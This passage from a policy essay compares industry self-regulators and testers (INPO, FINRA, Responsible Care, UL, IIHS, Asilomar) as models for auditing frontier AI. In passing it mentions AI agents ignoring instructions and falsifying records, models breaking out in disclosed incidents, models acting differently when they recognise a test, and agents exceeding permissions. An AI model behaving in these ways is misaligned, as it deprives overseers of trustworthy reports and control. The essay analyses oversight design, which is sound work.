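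An independent body could keep a list of qualified evaluators and assign them to companies for fixed terms that a company couldn't cut short after an unfavorable evaluation. Companies could agree to this without a law, but they would give up a good deal of control, and the companies that most needed a strict evaluator would have the least reason to accept one.

Better selection wouldn't make a company act on the results. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, including common standards, ways to tell affected outsiders about a failed check and a duty to fix what evaluators find. METR's record partly contradicts her, since Anthropic patched flaws without any such duty. Her argument is stronger for problems that are expensive to fix, because a company may prefer to keep studying them.

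### AVERI and audits without a mandate

Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI leading policy research, thinks customers and insurers could provide some of the missing pressure. After leaving in October 2024, he founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that argues for independent audits of frontier AI. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff. Some of the money came from employees of leading AI companies.

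Brundage and more than 30 other researchers have proposed four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The first roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models. The fourth would be rigorous enough for countries to rely on in a treaty. Such a scale could stop a company from presenting a two-day visit as equivalent to a year-long audit.

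Brundage expects that, without a government mandate, demand for audits will come from companies that use AI in critical work and fear hidden defects. Insurers might also require an evaluation before covering an AI developer or a business that depends heavily on AI. He says insurance "moves fast". Because this insurance would not be compulsory, a rich developer might choose to go without it.

The July attack makes his case about buyers somewhat stronger. Even a hospital group that wouldn't pay extra to protect strangers has a strong reason to care whether an agent on its own network will ignore instructions and falsify records. Buyers and the public therefore want much the same audit for that risk. A large customer could already require one in its contract if the developer needed the sale more than the customer needed the model.

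## Nuclear power and stockbroking: self-regulators with a regulator behind them

Insurers already put this kind of pressure on American nuclear power companies. A company that left the industry's private safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), could soon lose the insurance on its plants. INPO can't fine a company or close a reactor, but its criticism was once part of the reason the top executives of a large utility lost their jobs. FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulatory body, has much stronger powers because federal law grants them. A government regulator backs both bodies, so the question is how much of the regulating each does itself.

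### Why one plant's accident threatened every owner

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the public reaction kept the American industry from expanding for more than three decades.

Utilities with good safety records suffered along with the plant's owner. A company can't move a reactor or use it to make something else, so a careful owner could lose an investment of billions because of a careless one. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1996), Joseph Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews to describe how the owners responded.

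Nuclear plant owners already had a financial reason to watch each other. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that federal law had, since 1975, made every owner help pay for a major accident at any other owner's plant. But they would have to pay only after an accident, and they set up no serious system of mutual inspection until one had happened.

Their shared reputation also gave plant owners a reason to hide each other's failings. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they did.

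The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted strict government standards and also told the industry to set and police its own. The industry founded INPO two months later, in December 1979.

### Inspections, grades and insurance

One of the best public accounts of INPO is *Changing Business as Usual*, in which the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) examined INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At that time 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years.

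An INPO inspection team has about 20 people. Roughly a third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that one inspection. They spend two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they also watch operators handle simulated emergencies. Writing and reviewing the report takes another week or two. INPO avoids checklists because it doesn't want plant staff to think that safety means ticking boxes.

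INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5, which means problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown. It last gave a 5 in the late 1980s. About 40% of sites get a 1, and 10% to 15% get a 3 or 4. Every year, usually in November, INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and shows them every site's grade. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain why there. At dinner, INPO congratulates the owners of the plants graded 1 in front of everyone, which a former nuclear executive compared to winning an Academy Award.

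These are close to ideal conditions for peer pressure. The executives all run similar plants, they see everyone's results at once, and they can't easily dismiss a grade from a team that included engineers from their own industry. They can also lend staff to a struggling plant.

The grades affect what a utility pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the utilities it insures, covers damage to their plants, decontamination and interruptions to power generation. NEIL's staff may look at INPO's grades at least once a year but can't take copies, and NEIL charges lower premiums for sites with good grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show NEIL how it would get equivalent oversight. None had tried by 2011. If one had, NEIL's board would probably have discussed whether to cancel its cover.

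Ordinary insurance hadn't prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. A different insurer already covered the plant's liability to the public and seems to have made a real effort to monitor its clients. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for a company that insures AI, suggests that mutual insurers handle this kind of problem better. That seems plausible, since the owners of a mutual pay for each other's accidents.

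INPO also had enough money to do its job. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, about ten times what CAISI gets now, and it matched industry salaries for its staff of about 400.

### Peach Bottom: what INPO could not do alone

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found "clear evidence of declining performance" at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, according to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (TMIA). They described the problems as longstanding. The following year an inspector from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, saw an operator dozing at the controls.

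INPO sent more inspectors, met with Philadelphia Electric and wrote letters setting out its concerns, but the company's response didn't satisfy it. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. By then INPO had been pressing the company for more than two years, with grades, peer pressure and the insurance link available to it.

The shutdown made INPO's criticism much harder to ignore. Philadelphia Electric needed the NRC's permission to restart the plant, so it submitted a recovery plan. INPO convened a panel of industry experts, which condemned the plan as seriously flawed. INPO also harshly criticised the company's management. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

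Accounts differ on how openly INPO worked with the regulator. The oil-spill commission describes close cooperation, while *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, citing Rees, describes INPO as orchestrating the dismissals by leaking damaging information to the NRC. In both accounts, INPO made the expert judgement that the company's leaders were at fault, and the NRC had the power to keep the plant from earning money until the company dealt with the problem. After Peach Bottom, other utilities understood that an INPO letter could lead to NRC action that INPO had no authority to take itself, much as Ayres and Braithwaite's theory of persuasion backed by sanctions would predict.

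The case also shows a drawback of INPO's secrecy. INPO gives its assessments only to the utilities' chief executives and site managers. It shares useful lessons with other plants without naming the site. It also meets the NRC four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants. This confidentiality probably makes plant staff more candid. But people living near Peach Bottom had no way to know what INPO had found in 1984, so they couldn't press the company or the NRC to act sooner.

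### How much safer did INPO make the plants?

American reactors became safer by several measures between the 1980s and 2011. Automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and what *Changing Business as Usual* calls "collective radiation accident rates" fell to a sixth of their earlier level. The oil-spill commission credits INPO with part of this improvement.

It is hard to say how large a part INPO played. The NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Emergency shutdowns also cost utilities money, so owners had a reason to prevent them even without INPO. Every nuclear utility joined INPO, so there are no American plants outside it to compare. Rees's interviews are good evidence of how the pressure worked, but they don't show how much it improved safety.

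Coal ash offers a rough comparison within the same industry. After political opposition blocked regulation of the toxic ash from coal-fired power stations, electric utilities adopted a voluntary plan to manage it, and the US Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Its owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also ran nuclear plants that INPO inspected, so the same organisation was under demanding private oversight in one business and weak oversight in another. This single case doesn't prove that regulation made the difference, because a coal ash spill also threatens other utilities far less than a nuclear accident does. But it suggests that the engineers' good intentions were not enough.

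Neither INPO nor the NRC catches everything. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Both bodies had inspected the plant while the damage was growing. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, reviewed the NRC's work in 2010 and found that the agency audits only about 5% of activities at nuclear plants each year and had let a reactor at Indian Point, near New York City, keep operating with a liner that had leaked since at least 1993. A regulator can thus make a private body more effective even if its own inspections are poor.

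Offshore oil supports one part of the case for a safety body that doesn't lobby. The American Petroleum Institute wrote many of the industry's safety standards and was also its main lobbyist. Industry officials told the oil-spill commission that the institute's standards increasingly reflected what almost every company could already manage. The institute resisted a compulsory safety management system for years, until the Deepwater Horizon disaster. INPO leaves lobbying to a separate trade association, which makes it easier for its engineers to recommend something expensive. The example is mostly evidence against letting an industry's own lobbyists set its safety standards, because a nonprofit that lobbied for stricter AI rules would face a different temptation.

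### Stockbroking before and after it had the law behind it

American stockbrokers wrote rules for themselves long before there was a federal regulator. The federal appeals court in Washington recounts this history in a 2024 opinion, reprinted in Alpine Securities' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025). New York traders agreed on a set of rules in 1791, and by 1817 their exchange could expel a member who refused to comply. An expelled trader could no longer deal with the other members. This sanction was quite strong for anyone who needed the exchange, but it had no effect on dealers who traded elsewhere.

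In 1934 Congress put the exchanges under the supervision of the new Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Dealers outside the exchanges remained a problem because they were numerous and scattered.

Investment bankers had begun to write a code for this part of the business in 1933, under a New Deal law that let industries draft codes of fair competition and made those codes legally binding. The Supreme Court struck down the law in 1935. The bankers tried to continue with a voluntary association, but it had no power over dealers who didn't join, who were often the ones whose conduct most needed correcting. Both the SEC and leading firms came to support a new statute.

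The Maloney Act of 1938 let dealers form associations that registered with the SEC, wrote rules and disciplined their members. The SEC supervised them and kept the power to regulate directly. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. In 1939 the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) became the first general association of this kind.

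NASD membership was still optional, but the act gave dealers a strong commercial reason to join. NASD could forbid its members to give outsiders the discounts that dealers gave each other, so a firm that stayed out had trouble making money from new share issues. Prakash and Potoski think a voluntary club needs to offer its members a benefit, and this one was unusually effective because Congress allowed dealers to treat outsiders worse.

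Congress later strengthened both the association and its supervisor. Since 1975 NASD and its successor have needed the SEC's approval to change their rules, and the SEC can add or delete rules itself. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for almost all firms that deal with the public. In 2007 NASD merged with the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA, which has more than 3,000 member firms.

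FINRA can investigate, fine, suspend or expel its members. In July 2026, for example, the online broker Tastytrade agreed to pay $850,000 to settle claims that it hadn't properly checked whether customers' orders got good prices, according to Law360's *FINRA Fines Tastytrade Over Best Execution Rule Compliance*. A firm that contests a penalty can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, which reviews the evidence afresh, and finally to a federal court.

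In 2004 the SEC began a voluntary programme to supervise the largest investment banks, whose parent companies no regulator had the authority to supervise. The programme relied on the banks to assess their own risks. Bear Stearns's brokerage arm had to obey NASD, but its parent company could leave the SEC's programme at will. Bear Stearns nearly collapsed in March 2008 after heavy losses on mortgage investments, and that September the SEC's chairman ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Banks under compulsory supervision also failed that year, so compulsion alone wouldn't have saved Bear Stearns. But a supervisor is badly placed to demand that a bank give up profitable risks if the bank can leave its supervision at any time.

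### What the brokers' regulator missed

NASD's members had a good deal of influence over it, and this sometimes affected how it policed them. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers on Nasdaq, the electronic stock market NASD ran, almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for many stocks. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at customers' expense. The SEC concluded in 1996 that NASD had failed to police the dealers adequately. It made NASD promise to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement and give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its board. Without the SEC, customers would have had to rely on the dealers to reform their own regulator.

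Both bodies failed to catch Bernard Madoff's fraud. Madoff had been prominent at NASD and had chaired Nasdaq. His brokerage was a member of NASD and then FINRA, whose examiners visited it regularly. For many years he also claimed to invest clients' money but used new deposits to pay earlier clients. When he confessed in December 2008, his clients' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which had never existed.

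FINRA pointed out that it had no authority over investment advice, the part of the firm where Madoff committed the fraud, but its own review found that examiners had missed chances to look further. The SEC, which did have that authority, received six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008 and never carried out a competent investigation, according to its inspector general.

An AI body that tested models only before release, as Hassabis proposes, would have the same kind of blind spot for models that companies use internally. Madoff's standing in the industry is also a warning that examiners may find it hard to suspect a company whose leaders helped build the examiners' own organization.

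### Alpine Securities and the limits of private power

FINRA's strong powers have led to a constitutional challenge. The SEC sued Alpine Securities, a brokerage, in a case that ended with a $12 million penalty. After the SEC sued, Alpine changed its business model to stem its losses, replacing a $100 annual account fee with a fee of $5,000 a month, a 600-fold increase. In 2022, a FINRA panel found that Alpine had charged unreasonable fees and taken customers' securities. The panel ordered FINRA to expel the firm and told Alpine to stop charging the fees. Alpine appealed, which put the expulsion on hold, and sued FINRA. FINRA then accused Alpine of violating the fee order more than 35,000 times and began a faster procedure to expel it.

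Alpine argued that Congress had given too much government power to a private company. The law firm Sidley explains in *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) that, under the US Constitution, a private body can help to regulate only if a government agency can approve, reject or change its decisions. The SEC could normally do this with FINRA's penalties, but an expulsion under the fast procedure took effect at once, so the firm might have gone out of business before the SEC reviewed it.

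In November 2024 the appeals court provisionally ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or Alpine had missed the deadline to appeal. The court let the disciplinary case itself continue, though one of the three judges would have stopped that too. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal on 2 June 2025, which left FINRA's structure intact "for now", according to the law firm Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025). FINRA has since proposed that expulsions take effect later, according to FindKnowDo's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Challenge to FINRA Powers*.

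Other challenges have followed. In June 2026 a different appeals court ruled against a brokerage owner who had never registered with FINRA and claimed that it had no power over him. But the judges also raised doubts about penalising people without a jury trial (InvestmentNews, *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts*, 2026). In October a broker asked the Supreme Court to consider whether FINRA can impose fines through its own procedure (Corso, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*, 2026).

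In *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA's Illegal 'Private' Enforcement Regime* (2026), the New Civil Liberties Alliance, a group that sues federal agencies, complains both that FINRA acts without enough supervision and that supervision takes too long. The two complaints are in tension. The group describes the case of Frank Black, a North Carolina broker, which took ten years. FINRA spent four years investigating and penalising him, the SEC spent four more on his appeal, and reconsidering part of the case took another two.

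These cases matter for any American plan to give a private AI body control over releases. If the body could keep a model off the market, Congress would probably need to let a government agency review that decision quickly, perhaps before it took effect. A four-year review would be useless for a model its developer expects to replace in six months. A purely voluntary body avoids this difficulty because it exercises no government power, and its members can ignore it.

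### Which of the conditions hold for frontier AI?

Nuclear power and stockbroking didn't succeed under the same conditions, which helps to show which ones another industry can do without.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Stockbroking | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | Yes, 26 utilities in 2010 | No, more than 3,000 | Yes, among the leaders |
| One firm's failure hurts the rest | Strongly | Somewhat | Not much so far |
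| Safety or good conduct is measurable | Mostly | Mostly | Only in part |
| An existing regulator can act | Yes, the NRC | Yes, the SEC | In the EU, but only to a limited extent in the US |
| Leaving is costly | Yes, through insurance | Yes, by law | No |
| The body keeps its findings from the public | Yes | No, it publishes penalties | It varies |

Frontier AI has few enough leading companies for their chief executives to meet in one room, which helps peer pressure work. FINRA has operated without that advantage because the law compels thousands of firms to join.

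The AI companies' reputations are less closely tied together than they look. Anthropic listed its shares at an enormous valuation only months after it and OpenAI had disclosed break-ins by their models. Investors evidently didn't treat the incidents as a threat to the whole industry, the way Three Mile Island was treated. A worse accident might change that, as one did for the utilities, but then the safety body would get started only after serious harm had been done.

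AI companies also compete much more directly than the utilities did. In 1979 most American utilities were local monopolies, so they could let each other's engineers inspect their plants without risking their customers, and they could generally recover the cost of safety through electricity bills. An inspection of OpenAI by engineers on loan from Google would expose trade secrets to a rival. A 2026 proposal by Mark for an AI body like FINRA would instead put company staff on the committees that write the audit rules, which would use their knowledge without letting them into each other's labs.

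A frontier model's safety is harder to measure than a reactor operator's or a broker's conduct. An inspector can count a reactor's emergency shutdowns or compare a broker's fees with those of other firms. A frontier model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and a good score on last year's test is weak evidence that this year's model is safe. An annual meeting at which chief executives saw each other's grades would work only if they believed the grades. A body could begin with what is easier to measure, such as how quickly each company reports incidents and whether it repairs the flaws that testers find.

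The United States has no equivalent of the NRC that could keep a frontier model out of use until its developer's management improved. The administration's export controls on Anthropic's models briefly had a similar effect, but no private body could rely on them to support its findings. The European Commission has clearer powers, though they are new.

AI companies would probably find secrecy INPO's most attractive feature, but it is risky to copy on its own. INPO can keep a bad grade from the public because it tells the NRC when a plant has serious problems. If an American AI body promised the same confidentiality, a company could carry on after a damning assessment without anyone with the power to intervene knowing. The body's members could reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand that it would report serious findings to the European Commission and publish any finding that a company had not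 addressed within a fixed period.

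## Chemicals, product testing and gene research: bodies without legal power of their own

After the Bhopal disaster, the American chemical industry set up a programme with much the same aim as INPO's, but without outside inspectors, a link to insurance or a regulator that acted on its findings. In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in the Indian city killed thousands of people. Other chemical companies soon found that most Americans couldn't tell them apart from Union Carbide. The share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

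### Responsible Care expelled nobody

In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade group, launched Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices but set no performance targets. The pollution code, for instance, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices.

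Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but for at least the first decade it never did. Its approach, which one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", relied on meetings where leading companies could embarrass the laggards.

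*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 paper by the management scholars King and Lenox, tested whether the approach worked. Since 1987, federal law had required American factories to report their toxic emissions, whether or not they belonged to the association. The paper used ten years of these reports, from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

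King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They worked out how much a plant of a given size, making a given type of chemical, would normally emit. They classed a plant that emitted more than this as dirty for its kind, and a plant could improve its position only by cutting emissions faster than similar plants.

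Companies that polluted more than others of their kind were more likely to join. After joining, they improved more slowly than comparable non-members. After 1990, the yearly rate of emission cuts rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about 2 among members.

The result is weaker than it appears from those numbers. When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own earlier record, members' slower progress relative to similar plants was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would make them look dirtier. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the programme didn't speed up members' progress than that it slowed it down. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in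 this period, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

King and Lenox think dirty companies may join a clean-up programme because membership helps hide their poor record. If every company can point to the same codes, campaigners find it harder to pick out the worst one, and after an accident a member can argue that it was following accepted practice. Research on the same industry by Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, supports part of this explanation, finding that one company's accident did less harm to other companies after the programme began. Responsible Care thus seems to have protected its members' reputations without making them pollute less. A safety body that protected AI companies' reputations from each other's accidents would also remove their reason to police each other.

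### Fewer accidents but no less pollution

A simple comparison of members with non-members can mislead. It will make the programme look worse than it is if companies join because they find it hard to clean up and want help, and better than it is if they were going to clean up anyway and join for the publicity. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias by looking for things that pushed a company to join but had no direct effect on the plant they were studying. Suppose regulators in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant there. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway, and joining also brings in its Louisiana plant. The pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana, so a change there is more likely to come from the programme.

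Using this method and data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership set a plant back roughly four years. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the work, put the increase in air pollution per employee at 7% to 9% in some calculations and found no clear change in others. None of the versions found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

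The same two economists then got a much better result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three serious accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Serious accidents were those that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

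The programme probably prevented some accidents, but the larger figure, 69%, is hard to believe. The slides for Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* show that members had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 against 1.12 per 100 plants a year, so the benefit appears only after statistical adjustment. Even then it is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than most researchers use. The model also implies that, without the programme, 4.3% of member plants would have had an accident of any kind each year, but 6.7% would have had one involving leaks, explosions or breaches of rules related to the codes. The second category is part of the first, so the two estimates can't both be right.

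The campaign group PIRG, in *Irresponsible Care*, counted at least 25,188 accidents since 1990 at the association's member companies and said the number hadn't declined. It used a far broader definition of an accident. It looked only at members, so its count can't show how many accidents they would have had without the programme.

The findings on pollution and accidents are compatible. An explosion costs a company money in lawsuits, insurance and lost production, and managers can often reduce the risk by paying more attention to safety. Cutting pollution usually means buying new equipment, and the law left some of the reported chemicals unregulated, so a company could save money by continuing to emit them. Responsible Care seems to have helped companies do what was already in their interest. If a voluntary AI body works the same way, it will do better at stopping agents from deleting customers'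 files than at stopping models from helping a stranger make a weapon.

### Outside certification made little difference

In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced that its members would have to get certified by outsiders instead of assessing themselves. Certification started in 2005, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years, according to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2013).

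Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in the published version, compared 821 member and non-member plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that compulsory certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents either.

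These results are compatible with the earlier finding on accidents, because they measure only what the auditors added to a programme that had already run for 15 years. But they count against King and Lenox's hope that outside verification would let the programme "achieve its promise".

Much of the disappointment probably arose because the standard set no limit on emissions. Auditors had to establish only that a company had a system for setting goals and making progress, so a dirty plant with a well-run system could pass. The White House accord has a similar weakness because it lets companies write the standards for their own audits.

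Government rules also came to cover more of what Responsible Care asked for, from 13% in 1988 to 75% by 2002. By then, non-members had to do most of it too, which left the auditors less room to make a difference.

### How UL's mark became hard to avoid

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began with insurers who were worried about paying for fires. In 1893 Chicago held a world's fair lit by electricity, which was still so new that few people knew what wiring was safe. Fire insurers had William Merrill, a young electrical engineer from Boston, inspect the fair's wiring, and the next year they paid for him to open a small laboratory in the city.

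UL tests a sample of a product against a written standard. If the sample passes, the manufacturer may put UL's mark on the product, and inspectors then visit the factory unannounced to check that it's still making what UL tested. The manufacturer pays for the tests and the inspections. UL can withdraw the mark, but it can't stop anyone from selling an unmarked toaster, and no general federal law requires a toaster to carry the mark.

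Insurers, retailers and governments made UL's mark valuable. Insurers could charge more to cover buildings with untested wiring, which gave owners and builders a reason to ask for tested wiring. Large retailers came to demand the mark because they didn't want to be sued over fires. Cities adopted the National Electrical Code, first published in 1897, and their building inspectors looked for the mark when deciding whether equipment was acceptable. In the 1970s federal workplace rules began to require approved electrical equipment, and at first they named only two laboratories, UL and Factory Mutual. By then UL had been testing products for more than 75 years, so the state strengthened a system that insurers and buyers had already built.

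The same combination can work quickly. In late 2015 hoverboards, which are self-balancing electric scooters, began to catch fire, and Amazon took many of them off sale that December. UL had a standard for their electrical systems early in 2016. In February the Consumer Product Safety Commission warned manufacturers and importers that it would treat boards that didn't meet the standard as hazardous and could seize them at the border. UL wrote the standard faster than a federal agency normally could, but it relied on the commission to keep unsafe boards out of the country.

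A determined manufacturer can still cheat. Federal Pacific Electric, whose circuit breakers went into millions of American homes, got UL's mark for years by deceiving UL's testers. The company that had bought it disclosed this in 1980. Unlike some frontier models, a circuit breaker can't detect a test, so Federal Pacific had to arrange the deception itself.

### Crash ratings and the 2012 test

Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit that crashes new cars and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. It has no power over carmakers, but it doesn't need their permission to test a car because it can buy one from a dealer.

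By 2012 almost every new car got a good rating in IIHS's original frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width takes the impact, but people were still dying in frontal crashes. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), about a quarter of the crashes that killed or badly injured drivers of well-rated cars were "small overlap" crashes, where only the front corner hits a tree, a pole or another car. The impact misses the main structure meant to absorb it. IIHS therefore added a test in which a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph with 25% of its width, on the driver's side. About 10% of the first vehicles it tested were rated good, and 40% poor.

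After IIHS told carmakers how the test would work, four of them changed cars already in production in the second half of 2012, as Cars.com reported in *Honda Shines, Toyota Falls in Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2012). Ford and Nissan altered the structure of their cars, while Subaru and Volkswagen changed the airbag controls, according to Work Truck, a trade magazine. By 2014 thirteen carmakers had redesigned models, Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues (2014) found in *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance*. Some strengthened the cabin, some made the fenders absorb more energy, and some added parts that push the car sideways, away from the barrier. Today virtually every vehicle IIHS tests is rated good.

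Carmakers also improved the protection IIHS measured before they improved other kinds. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* reports that carmakers had made structural changes to 97 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of which then got a good rating, but that cars that protected the driver well could leave the front passenger at risk. IIHS had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that got improvements onto the road sooner. In 2017 it added a passenger-side test.

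*IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) compared driver deaths with police reports of frontal crashes, adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. Drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. Crash records don't identify small-overlap crashes, so this figure covers all frontal crashes, and the benefit in small-overlap crashes is probably larger. However, careful people may be more likely both to look up crash ratings and to wear a seat belt, which would make the cars rated good look safer than they are.

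IIHS (2026) estimates that vehicle improvements made in response to five of its tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. It calculated how many more people would have died if the share of cars rated good had never risen. This method credits the ratings with every improvement, including those carmakers would have made anyway because of federal standards, lawsuits or better technology, so the real number is probably lower. IIHS also has a stake in the answer. But carmakers changed cars on the production line within months of a new test, which is hard to explain without the ratings.

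Federal law already set minimum crash standards for cars, and the ratings encouraged carmakers to exceed them. IIHS dropped its roof-strength test in 2022 because the government had adopted similar requirements.

### Biologists pause, and the funder takes over

By the early 1970s biologists could join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a relative of bacteria that live in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and Berg postponed the experiment after a colleague warned him about it. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would give them DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. Several of the signers were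 leaders in the field, so the request covered their own work as well as their rivals'.

Nobody is known to have broken the pause, which lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and decided that most of the work could go ahead under precautions matched to its danger. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and scientists would not do the most dangerous experiments.

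The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of America's biological research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Laboratories had to follow them or risk losing their grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a scientist in Los Angeles, used genetically altered cells to treat two patients abroad without the approval he needed, and he lost some of his federal funding.

The guidelines didn't bind companies that paid for their own research. Congress considered several bills to cover these companies in the late 1970s but passed none. Most companies said they would follow the guidelines voluntarily. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed a law that applied the guidelines to every laboratory in the city, regardless of who funded it.

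Asilomar is a strong example of voluntary restraint, but it gives little support for keeping the state out. The 1974 letter asked NIH to set up a committee and write guidelines. The scientists held back for a few months, when their field had no products to sell and almost everyone in it knew each other, and then a government funder took over. Frontier AI companies, by contrast, are competing to sell products.

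### Could a buyer or an insurer do this for AI?

Fire insurers and retailers made UL's mark matter before the state did, car buyers and insurers made crash ratings matter, and NIH funding kept biologists to their rules. Public distrust put pressure behind Responsible Care, but few people outside the industry could tell clean members from dirty ones and reward the clean ones. *The Global Diffusion of Environmental Clubs* (Holtmaat, Adolph and Prakash, 2019) reports that foreign customers gave the programme some support. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* gives King's later view that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and have an impartial party check compliance.

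The crash ratings are probably the easiest of these to copy. A group of insurers could buy ordinary access to the leading AI agents, give them all the same office tasks, and publish how often each one exceeded its permissions or falsified a record. They wouldn't need the developers' consent, although the developers could try to block the testers' accounts. Insurers gave IIHS $600 million over 26 years, or about $23 million a year. METR raised commitments for three times that annual amount in six months, so money doesn't look like the main obstacle. Insurers that cover businesses against cyberattacks and computer failures would have a reason to pay for the tests, and they could charge a customer less for using a well-rated agent, as fire insurers could for tested wiring.

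Such ratings would miss models that developers use only internally, and would do little about weapons, which most business customers have no commercial reason to worry about. Life insurers might care more. If an engineered virus killed thousands of their policyholders, they would have to pay the claims no matter who had caused it, so their reason to prevent it wouldn't depend on proving that an AI developer was liable. A single life insurer would bear only a small part of the loss and might leave the testing to others, but car insurers solved that problem by funding IIHS together.

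Roughly 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so IIHS can check whether cars that do well in its tests protect people in real crashes. Nobody can check a test for bioweapons risk that way, so an insurer would have little reason to set prices by it.

A large enough buyer, such as the US government, could act more like NIH by refusing to buy models from a developer that had failed an independent audit. This would need no new power over the developer. But many biologists would have struggled to continue without NIH's money, while a leading AI company could lose its government contracts and still fund itself from other customers and investors.

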